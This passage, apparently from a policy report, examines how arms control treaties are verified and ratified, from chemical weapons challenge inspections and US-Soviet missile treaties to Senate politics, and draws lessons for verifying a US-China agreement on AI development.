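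Andersson Sundén and colleagues give logistics as one reason that multilateral treaties use international inspectors while bilateral treaties use national ones. Two states can inspect each other, but the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would form more than 18,000 pairs. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Two rivals need such a body less because each trusts its own inspectors and can retaliate if the other side obstructs them. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

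A few coding errors could not explain the gap between 95 and 53 percent, but the gap rests on fewer than 99 independent cases. Each agreement contributes about three mechanisms, and American and Soviet or Russian negotiators wrote many of the bilateral agreements, often building on their previous treaty. The figures may therefore mostly reflect the habits of one pair of states. The database also records the mechanisms in each agreement, whether or not anyone used them, and it cannot include inspections in treaties that governments failed to sign.

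*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to score the strength of verification in 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, how automatically inspections start, how many phases of a weapon's life they cover, whether the inspectors are independent, and whether the agreement has provisions on satellites and other national technical means.

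| Agreement | Score | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 59 | The two parties |
| New START (2010) | 57 | The two parties |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 54 | The two parties |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 49 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36 | The parties, by flying over each other |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 19 | No inspectorate |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17 | The parties |

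The strongest verification was between the two states that had most to fear from each other. Wan and colleagues attribute this to "political symmetry", since both had the incentive and the ability to demand rigorous checks. The danger of the weapon explains less, since treaties on high-risk weapons score only about 14 points higher on average than the others, and the Biological Weapons Convention scores near the bottom.

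These scores depend on the team's choice of weights. The team gave the least weight to independent inspectors and awarded points for satellite provisions, which appear almost entirely in bilateral treaties. Both choices favour the agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Antarctic Treaty's low score is odd, because the treaty lets its main parties send observers anywhere on the continent at any time. The scores are a better measure of how elaborate the inspection machinery is than of how likely it is to catch a cheat.

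### The inspection nobody has requested

Chennery and colleagues found that institutions run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for checking a challenge, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. On paper, then, states usually give the most confrontational inspections to a neutral body. The best-known example is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to send a team at short notice to a site in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

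Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains how the voting rules protect the right to request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, normally needs a two-thirds majority to act. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote to stop it, so a few powerful allies of the accused state cannot block it. The host can still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the team enters, which the convention calls managed access. It also has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let them onto the site. That is long enough to remove a truckload of gas cylinders, though the inspectors may watch the exits in the meantime.

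No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American military strikes, and by 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks in the country. The council had already agreed that inspectors should visit any Syrian site a member named and that no vote could stop them, but no member used that power either. According to Trapp, governments apparently feared the political risk, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure. The OPCW's director-general instead negotiated two special missions with the Syrian government, one to establish whether attacks had happened and the other to check Syria's declaration of its weapons.

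The missions got inspectors into the country, but their scope depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. They also lacked terms of reference negotiated by the members, which left them open to charges of bias. How much they missed became clearer after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and a more cooperative one took over, although the inspectors' instruments had changed little. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 an OPCW team working with the new government found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), a report in Arabic. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

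The United States says that Sudan's army used chemical weapons in 2024, and Human Rights Watch says it has strong evidence of chlorine attacks. Sudan denies this. Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, reports that instead of offering the OPCW access, Sudan set up a national committee, which found no evidence against the army, and invited American experts to investigate on the ground. Sudan preferred a visit from its accuser to one from a neutral body, perhaps because it could bargain over the terms of a bilateral visit.

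Washington replied that only independent verification would be enough. Yet The National (2026) reported in September that governments had used only the milder procedure of asking Sudan for clarification, although any of them could have triggered a challenge inspection. In late November the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said that Sudan's answers still lacked detail, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026).

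One reason for this reluctance is that if inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it. That might well happen in Sudan, because chlorine is commonly used to treat water and a store of it proves little two years after an attack. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. Each year without a request also makes the first one a bigger event. An AI agreement would have the same difficulties, since a data centre is at least as easy to explain away as a chlorine tank, and the two states most likely to be accused are themselves great powers.

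### What China and Russia refuse

China accepts frequent international inspections of its chemical industry. China Daily counted 593 in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, about two a month. In a paper on these routine inspections, China (2023) said they had worked well overall and increased trust between members.

China is warier of inspections that begin with one government accusing another. Its *Position Paper* (2008) on challenge inspections calls them a tool for exceptional circumstances with "special political ramifications", and says that the Chemical Weapons Convention's authority depends on whether members can prevent abuse or penalise it. In November 2025 Wang Daxue, a senior arms control official, complained that the OPCW was becoming politicised and resorting to votes where it used to seek consensus, according to China Daily (2025). These statements suggest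 that China objects less to inspectors than to procedures that its rivals can start or a majority can impose.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case than chemical factories. China has long argued that a state with a small arsenal should be open about its policy and intentions, but that larger powers have no right to demand to know how many weapons it has. Secrecy protects a small force more than a large one, because a rival that knows where 20 missiles are might destroy them all. China's argument gets weaker as its arsenal grows.

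Russia's objections are more directly about military danger and equal treatment. In August 2022 it barred American inspectors from its nuclear bases, saying that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. When Putin suspended New START six months later, he said that Western specialists had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and called it absurd for NATO countries to expect to inspect them. Moscow had reason to want an excuse for suspending the treaty, so these statements may not give its real motive. But the complaint about the bases is a clear example of the transparency-security trade-off, and better radiation detectors would not have resolved it.

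Russia has also opposed investigations on other states' territory. After a joint UN-OPCW team blamed the Syrian armed forces for several attacks, Russia repeatedly vetoed Security Council resolutions extending the team's mandate. The OPCW's members then voted in 2018 to create a new team that could name those responsible. Trapp notes that the decision is legally binding but that some governments consider it an unauthorised amendment of the convention.

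Even a state that opens every site can limit an inspection by narrowing the questions inspectors may answer. OPCW experts found a riot control agent, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids in warfare, in samples from the front in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the organisation explaining that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". The AI auditors that Forethought proposes would work from an agreed list of questions, so their usefulness would depend on which questions the states agreed to include.

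### Do remote checks avoid the objection?

Remote monitoring has some of the features that China accepts. It is routine, it can treat all members alike, and it can start without an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutions rely on it eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other do. The IAEA leaves cameras and seals in nuclear plants, and the test-ban treaty's organisation runs a network of 337 facilities.

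For AI, the three researchers propose a global network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit the largest sites regularly and others when something looked wrong. A government would have fewer foreign inspectors on site, but it would have to send abroad a continuous record of its industry. Unlike an inspection lasting a few days, hourly power readings over ten years could show when a country's factories were short of orders or when its army was busy. As AI improves, a rival could also learn more from old readings.

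Their proposal also tries to overcome governments' reluctance to accuse one another, by having an unusual pattern of computing trigger a challenge inspection automatically. The idea is attractive, but it depends heavily on the alarm's accuracy. Suppose that the network makes 26,000 checks a year, one a week at each of 500 data centres, and gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks. It would order 26 unnecessary challenge inspections a year, whereas no government has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even at one false alarm in ten thousand, it would order two or three. China's worry about abuse would shift to who wrote the software and who can change its settings, and governments would fight over the threshold during the negotiations instead of over each visit. That may still be an improvement, since they would settle the threshold before they knew whom an alarm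 would embarrass.

A similar objection applies to foreign satellites. The American-Soviet treaties protected them, but all ten clauses in the data that forbid interfering with another state's monitoring, and all seven that forbid concealment, are in bilateral treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union each had satellites, so both benefited about equally from this protection. In a treaty among many states, most members would promise not to block or hide from monitoring by a few powers, and would get no similar view in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that a multilateral AI treaty with such protection would be new.

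### States and companies outside the deal

Two governments can sign an agreement about AI, but they do not control everything it covers. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives several examples from the enforcement of American chip export rules. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of Chinese public tenders found at least eleven organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services, which does not require the chips to enter China.

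If a Chinese company rented computing power in a third country to train a model, the training would be out of reach of inspectors in China, and the third country would not have signed the agreement. The INF Treaty had a similar problem, because American missiles stood in five European countries and Soviet ones in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The superpowers obtained those governments' consent to inspections in separate agreements. Getting consent from every country with a large data centre would be harder than getting it from a handful of allies, particularly if some countries' leaders saw hosting data centres as a way to stay out of the rivalry.

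Private companies own most of the chips, so much of the work would fall to them. They would have to keep the records and admit inspectors who might work for a competitor's government. Chemical companies have accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate on the OPCW partly for that reason. But they think hiring would be difficult. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate could come to depend on people who recently worked for the companies they inspect, or who hope to.

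Some governments struggle to complete even the paperwork that a treaty requires. Trapp reports that at the end of 1999, more than two years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing. The United States was late with both its implementing law and its industry declaration. In 2013, 97 members had still not adopted all the national measures the convention requires. Many lacked the necessary laws, staff or technical knowledge, and most were not hiding anything. The OPCW treated these failures as requests for help.

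States without satellites also depend on others for evidence. Baker notes that IAEA inspectors learn about suspected secret sites partly from tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them. A small state on the IAEA's board then has to judge a rival's guilt from information that a few powerful governments selected. The dispute over Iraq's weapons before 2003 is a reason to be cautious about such information. Allies of a great power are better placed because they may see some of its intelligence, but they still depend on its willingness to share. Trachtenberg thinks US allies may feel less secure as the United States tries to reassure them while deterring both Russia and China. A private bargain between Washington and Beijing could add to that unease.

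AI would widen this gap if only two or three countries could build the models that analyse the evidence. The OPCW's handling of chemical samples suggests a partial remedy. It sends samples to accredited laboratories in several countries, including two in China, and each laboratory has to keep passing tests. An AI agreement could have several national institutes analyse the same data with different models, and allow action only when the institutes agreed. The institutes would need regular tests on cases whose answers the organisers already knew. A state with no institute of its own could at least choose which institutes to believe.

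### The case that some governments will cheat

Some critics think this effort is misplaced because the other side does not want what a treaty offers. Trachtenberg, quoting the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least, argues that the United States does not need a treaty with Britain and cannot get a useful one with Russia or China. Their aims are opposed to its own, and he thinks transparency would not change them. He would talk to Russia and China but not negotiate, and he cites a long record of Soviet and Russian violations. The largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to strike American forces came after the ABM Treaty, which Americans had hoped would make such a build-up unnecessary.

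Dodge and Hochberg apply the argument to AI and China. They expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, because American courts would make American companies obey while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also point out that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing email without any change an inspector could detect. They would rather deny China chips, cloud access and expertise for as long as possible.

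Their prediction that China would cheat is based on analogies with interwar Germany, the Soviet Union and China's own trade conduct. It could be right, but a government would say the same of any rival, and they offer no direct evidence about China's intentions on AI. The point about China being behind is stronger because it would hold even if nobody cheated. If the limit were above China's present level, China could catch up legally while the United States stood still. A duty to declare training runs, like Daley's, avoids much of this problem because it does not slow anyone down.

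Their case against verification is harder to reconcile with their own policy. Export controls also depend on knowing where chips go and who uses them, and the smuggling and cloud rentals they describe are cases where governments failed to find out. Governments that could track chips well enough to deny them to China for ten years could also count them for a treaty, and if they can't track them that well, chips will get past the export controls too.

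The usual reply to both articles is that verification exists for parties that distrust each other. Allies do not station inspectors at each other's missile factories. The American and Soviet governments that negotiated the INF Treaty and START I, two of the three highest-scoring agreements in Wan and colleagues' ranking, had spent four decades preparing for war with each other. Coe and Vaynman's model shows that a treaty can work between rivals that do not share goals, provided that each would lose more by cheating than by complying. The record of violations shows that Moscow was willing to cheat, but also that Washington could detect at least some of the cheating.

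The reply has less force against a government that expects nothing bad to happen when it is caught.

### After the violation is found

Dodge and Hochberg's best example is the Versailles Treaty, which limited German arms after the First World War. The other powers knew that Germany was breaking it but lacked the political will to act, so better monitoring would not have solved the problem.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, with the invented numbers used earlier, a closed deal needed a 0.43 chance of detecting secret arming if A always responded to violations. If A acted on only half of the violations it detected, the chance of detection would have to be about 0.86. If A acted on fewer than 43 percent of them, even perfect detection would not deter B from arming secretly. A reputation for acting on modest evidence can therefore deter B more than an expensive monitoring system.

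International bodies have few ways to respond to violations. The OPCW's members can suspend some of a violator's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or refer the case to the UN, where Russia and China can each veto action in the Security Council. They suspended some of Syria's rights, but the civil war went on. Syria has since recovered those rights, and the UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* credits the new government's cooperation, including the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026. That cooperation resulted from the old government's defeat in the war, not from the penalty.

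States have even fewer options against a great power. In November 2026 Ukraine published a report concluding that Russia uses riot control agents on the battlefield. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* says that OPCW staff had confirmed that the report's methods were sound, and Britain proposed a further investigation to identify who was responsible. A year earlier Britain had been trying to keep Russia off the Executive Council, which judges compliance. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that Sudan lost its council seat in elections on 24 November, but Rwanda, which nobody had accused, also lost its seat, so this may not have been a punishment.

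In practice, the injured state has to enforce an agreement itself. The United States has imposed two rounds of sanctions on Sudan without needing anyone's permission. It had fewer ways to respond to Russia's forbidden missile, and it eventually left the INF Treaty, which freed it to build such missiles too. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably rely on the same remedy, with a state that caught the other cheating resuming its own training runs. To make that threat believable, each would have to keep enough chips, engineers and electricity ready to restart quickly, and its rival would see that reserve as preparation for breaking the deal.

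## How does domestic politics decide which agreements are signed and kept?

Governments that make agreements with rivals they distrust must also satisfy people at home who distrust those rivals even more. The nuclear test ban talks from 1958 to 1963 show how this can decide an agreement's terms. The talks stalled because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and the treaty of August 1963 did not ban underground tests.

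### Three inspections or seven

Seismic instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that American officials then settled on 20 inspections a year, enough to examine a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year.

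Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among the doubtful tremors and inspectors had chosen sites at random. The table gives the chance that they would have visited at least one real test, first with 100 doubtful tremors and then with 20, as if better instruments had made it possible to rule out the other 80.

| Inspections a year | 100 doubtful tremors | 20 doubtful tremors |
|---|---|---|
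| 3 | 14% | 60% |
| 7 | 31% | 92% |
| 20 | 68% | 100% |

Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the real odds were better than these. Whether 14 or 31 percent is enough is a judgment about how much a few secret tests would have helped the Soviet Union and how dangerous a world without a ban would be, and Americans disagreed about both. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. Conservative Republicans in the Senate had insisted on an ironclad system. President Kennedy's officials had treated eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating, but Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

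The number of inspections Khrushchev offered was equally political. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, he offered three in 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, when Moscow said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". At the end of 1962 he again offered two or three. In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

Better detection helped narrow the gap between the American and Soviet positions, but new data also widened it. The table suggests that better detection should have settled the matter, since with only 20 doubtful tremors, Khrushchev's three inspections would have caught a cheat more often than Washington's seven would have with 100. The American demand did fall from 20 inspections to seven in under three years, and *Towards a Test Ban*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported in 1963 that advances in seismology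 had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted. But in 1959 the United States had produced findings that wrongly suggested the scientists had badly underestimated how hard underground tests were to identify, and critics of a ban developed elaborate theories about how Moscow could evade it. Daley expects domestic opponents of AI agreements to use any remaining doubt in the same way, to demand more assurance.

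The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, doubted that anyone could verify a test ban, but they also wanted to go on testing. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority only through an energetic test programme. A perfect seismograph would have settled their doubts about verification, but they would still have objected to giving up the tests.

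The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, which dealt with both problems, because no inspectors had to enter the Soviet Union and the weapons laboratories could carry on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then supported the treaty, on conditions that included further testing and better American monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and underground testing became routine.

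### Bargaining at home and abroad

A leader bargains with a foreign government and a home audience at the same time, and a deal is possible only if some set of terms is acceptable to all three. Political scientists call this a two-level game, a term from a 1988 article by Robert Putnam. In early 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev were only four inspections apart in their test ban talks, but Kennedy also needed the Senate's approval, and the Joint Chiefs could have defeated a treaty there by testifying against it.

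A demanding home audience can also help a leader negotiate. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate will reject anything weaker may get better terms from the rival, an idea usually credited to Thomas Schelling. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), which models this kind of bargaining mathematically, finds that hawks have more leverage than doves to renegotiate after an election because they can credibly threaten to walk away. But if voters choose the candidate they expect to bargain best in future, a hawk may reject a deal that would benefit both countries now, presumably because signing it would remove a reason to re-elect a tough negotiator. In extreme cases the hawk ends up with a worse deal than a dove would have accepted.

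### The price of a dove's treaty

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) argues that dovish leaders can make peace with an enemy, but have to give up more than hawks to do it. This contrasts with the old saying that it took a Nixon to go to China, which means that only a leader with a hawkish record can risk making peace.

In one model, the president knows whether the rival is likely to comply and most senators do not. A hawk would not cut weapons unless the rival would comply, so a hawk's signature reassures the Senate. A dove might want to cut weapons even if the rival would not comply, so senators learn little from a dove's signature. If a senator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Russia will comply, a hawk's signature should raise that estimate to nearly 100 percent, while a dove's should leave it at 60.

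A dovish president therefore needs a well-informed senator to vouch for the treaty. Defence specialists in the Senate tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so they can ask for something in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not limit. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. In their model, an endorsement won this way still carries information, because the specialist would demand far more to endorse an unsafe treaty and other senators can see what the president conceded.

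Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements signed since 1963. Congress approved all nine that Republican presidents had signed, with fewer than three senators voting against on average. It approved four of the six that Democrats had signed. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 and never voted on SALT II, and the five Democratic treaties that reached a vote averaged 22 votes against. The difference in success rates is weak evidence by itself that the president's party matters, because if party made no difference, both failures would be agreements signed by Democrats about one time in seven.

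So the argument rests mainly on two pairs of similar agreements, which Kreps and colleagues traced through archives and interviews.

| Agreement | President | How each side would check | What the president conceded | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | Satellites | Funds for a new submarine and bomber, which his officials wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Satellites | Real growth of about 4% in defence spending | None |
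| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush (Republican) | No new system; relied on START I's inspections | Almost nothing | None against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | New inspections and data exchanges | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

Carter came closer to winning Senate approval of SALT II than most accounts suggest. One historian of the treaty thinks the Senate would have approved it in August 1979. Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber, which made him look weak on defence, and the Republican leader in the Senate opposed the treaty. Carter's officials then sought the support of Sam Nunn, a Democrat other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. On 12 December 1979, Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that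 month, and he gave up on the vote.

Obama's officials had at least thirty exchanges with Jon Kyl, whom Republicans had in effect made their negotiator. The officials raised their initial offer of $80 billion after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections. Kyl still refused, and they won Bob Corker's endorsement instead.

The second pair suggests that better verification may not win votes. The Moscow Treaty added no checks and passed without opposition. New START created a full inspection system and faced 26 votes against, partly because the new system gave senators more to criticise. Two treaties cannot settle the question, and relations with Russia had worsened since it invaded Georgia in 2008. But the vote followed the president's party much more closely than the quality of the checks.

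Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that in their model a senator who distrusts the rival behaves exactly like one who wants to deny the president a victory. Better monitoring can persuade only the senator who distrusts the rival. Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarisation to raise the premium, especially for Democrats, until some presidents decide not to pay it. The premium also reduces the benefit of an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is worthwhile because both sides save money by arming less, and a president who wins votes by funding new weapons spends part of that saving.

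### Upheaval as an opening

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political volatility in a rival country, such as a change of leader or a wave of protests, makes agreements more likely. She defines volatility as a significant change in a country's political conditions that raises the possibility of a shift in its foreign policy. Outsiders seldom know which way the policy will go, so they only become less sure of their earlier beliefs, and the effect depends on what those beliefs were.

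The invented numbers below illustrate the argument. A deal with an honest rival is worth 10 to a state, and no deal is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without monitoring, 8 with light monitoring and 3 with intrusive monitoring, which catches violations early. Light monitoring itself lowers the state's payoff by 1.3, and intrusive monitoring lowers it by 3, largely by exposing secrets.

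| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal understanding | Agreement with light monitoring | Agreement with intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | Light monitoring |
| 50% | −5.0 | −0.3 | 0.5 | Intrusive monitoring |
| 90% | −17.0 | −7.5 | −4.7 | No deal |

States that get on well need no formal agreement. If domestic upheaval raises their estimate of the chance of being cheated from 10 to 30 percent, they sign one with light monitoring as insurance, which Vaynman calls hedging. States that expect to be cheated sign nothing. If upheaval lowers that estimate from 90 to 50 percent, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive checks. Vaynman calls this risking.

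Confidential inspections would make the second path easier. If AI cut the cost of intrusive monitoring from 3 to 1 in this example, a state could accept a deal with a rival that was up to 69 percent likely to cheat, compared with 54 percent before.

Vaynman tested the argument by cataloguing about 225 agreements since 1713 and comparing pairs of states that signed agreements with pairs that did not. She measured volatility by changes of leader or cabinet, and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. Separate statistical models estimate whether a pair signs an agreement and how intrusive the monitoring is. In her 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the study covering 1816 to 2007, both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely after she controlled for other causes. The effect on monitoring depended on the two states' previous relations, as the theory predicts.

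Vaynman's main case is the INF Treaty, which included very intrusive inspections. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers met him to settle how much verification to demand, and they argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had similar doubts about Washington. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were trying to judge how Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' election losses would affect American policy. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped to produce the treaty, since a government certain that its rival would cheat would have had no reason to negotiate.

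Gorbachev also turned out to want an agreement, which makes the case hard to interpret. American officials may have become less certain, or they may simply have recognized that he wanted one. The Soviet Union had changed leaders in 1982 and 1984 without an INF agreement following, so a new leader is not enough. Leaders change somewhere in the world every year, but arms control agreements are only slightly more common than wars between states, so upheaval at best creates an opportunity that governments usually miss.

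The theory is also about why states sign agreements, and upheaval can end agreements too. Vaynman's other cases include the Lahore Declaration of February 1999, in which India and Pakistan agreed to measures such as notifying each other of missile tests. Within months, the two armies were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, after a change of president. But the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel, has lasted.

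### Treaty, executive agreement or pledge

A president who doubts that two thirds of the Senate will approve a treaty can instead submit an executive agreement to both houses of Congress, where it needs only ordinary majorities, as Nixon did with the SALT I limits on offensive missiles. Presidents can also make some agreements on their own authority, or exchange informal pledges with a rival. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to push presidents towards these routes.

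| Arrangement | Approval in the United States | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Testing moratorium, 1958 | None | Lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed tests |
| SALT I limits on missiles, 1972 | 88–2 in the Senate, 329–7 in the House | Set limits for five years |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 88–2 in the Senate | Lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
| SALT II, 1979 | None | Both sides observed it for about seven years |
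| INF Treaty, 1987 | 93–5 in the Senate | Lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew |

Both treaties lasted far longer than the pledges, but ratification may not be the reason, because governments probably choose treaties for limits they already expect to keep. A president needs 67 Senate votes to join a treaty if every senator votes, but George W. Bush and Donald Trump each withdrew from one of the two without asking the Senate.

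Even so, a treaty offers some protection that a pledge lacks. The ABM and INF treaties both required six months' notice of withdrawal, which gave the other side time to react. The testing moratorium, which President Eisenhower announced in August 1958 as a one-year halt, had no such rule. It continued while negotiators worked on a permanent ban, but the Pentagon and the Soviet military both pressed constantly to resume tests. Khrushchev gave in first and resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

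SALT II is the best evidence that informal restraint can work. Reagan had attacked the treaty as a candidate, but he kept to its limits as president until 1986. It probably helped that each side could check the main limits by satellite without the other's permission, that each could stop whenever the other did, and that Reagan never had to defend the treaty in a vote. But because neither side had ratified it, he faced no legal obstacle to abandoning it once he decided that it no longer served the United States.

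Extending an old agreement is another way to avoid a vote. The Senate had approved New START with an option for a five-year extension, so President Biden could extend it in 2021 without having to win senators over again. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, quotes the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, complaining that Biden "gave it up for free" and lost leverage over Russia. The extension kept the treaty's limits in force, but an opponent could reasonably see it as a lost chance to bargain for more.

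A president would find it harder to bypass Congress on an AI agreement than on a missile agreement. A president can order the armed forces to keep missiles below a limit, because the government owns the missiles. Most advanced chips belong to private companies, and Daley's proposed duty to declare training runs would need national laws to make those companies keep records and admit monitors. A contested bill has usually needed 60 votes in the Senate, as well as a majority in the House. An executive agreement that depends on such a law would therefore need at most seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty. A promise by governments not to use AI in a certain way, such as in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, would need no such law.

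### Who has a stake in an AI agreement?

Ordinary businesses rarely lobby over nuclear arms control, because few of them gain or lose much from it. Kreps and colleagues contrast this with trade agreements, in which many industries have a stake, bring their own information to Congress and expect something in return. An AI agreement would be more like a trade deal, because chip makers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers and AI developers would all have reason to lobby. One senator's endorsement might then no longer be enough.

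In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would bring serious risks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, examined the letter and found some evidence for rapid automation. But it judged that the case for the risks, and for pacing as the answer, rests on arguments that are harder to measure. It also called the term "pacing" vague.

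It is unclear whether the letter will persuade Congress. The signatories know more about AI than most legislators, and many are arguing against their financial interest, since they would benefit from faster development. But in Kreps and colleagues' model, an endorsement works because the endorser would clearly reject a bad deal, and employees who want AI to slow down may look like doves who would accept almost any agreement. A sceptical senator would probably learn more from a general or an intelligence chief. The letter also asks for tools rather than limits, so it is easy to support and doesn't show how many signatories would back a particular treaty.

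According to the Institute for Progress, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis have also suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI development. A general statement commits a company to little. Companies' interests would become clearer when negotiators chose a limit, since a ceiling between two companies' present levels would require only the more advanced one to stop.

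The institute's 23 recommendations resemble a package that could win over both hawks and doves. Doves would get joint guidelines with China, a data centre built to be fully verifiable, and at least $84 million a year for the government's centre for AI standards. Hawks would get tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft of AI models, and more electricity for data centres. But Beijing might object to what the hawks would get. Moscow does not seem to have minded when Carter and Obama promised more military spending, but export controls fall directly on China, which is supposed to sign the agreement.

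The military's interests could be easier to accommodate. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs accepted a nuclear test ban that still allowed underground testing, and they accepted both SALT agreements in return for new weapons. A requirement to declare large AI training runs would not stop an army from using AI in drones, intelligence or logistics. The more an agreement covered those uses, the more it would resemble the comprehensive test ban that the Chiefs opposed.

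### When the public notices

Voters seldom follow arms control closely. Shortly before the New START vote in December 2010, the Pew Research Center found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Opponents can ignore this kind of support at little political risk, which is one reason a few specialist senators can have so much influence.

Public opinion mattered more to the test ban because people were afraid of radioactive fallout. An American test in 1954 had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. Later that year Eisenhower told his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The 1963 treaty stopped the fallout but let testing continue, which removed much of the public's reason to demand a complete ban. A first agreement on AI could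 similarly weaken public demand for a broader one if it dealt with one frightening incident and left most development alone.

Fear could also lead governments to restrict AI at home instead of reaching agreements with rivals. The Institute for Progress warns that if serious harm came before officials had prepared, they might turn to crude measures such as a recently proposed ban on data centres. A national ban would limit a country's own AI but give it no way to check on its rival.

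Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the danger of nuclear war has so far not been vivid enough to force leaders to negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis made that danger vivid, and Weisiger sees nothing comparable since. He also doubts that a new crisis would reliably help, because a government that gained something by threatening nuclear war might decide to keep the threat.

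### Politics in Moscow and Beijing

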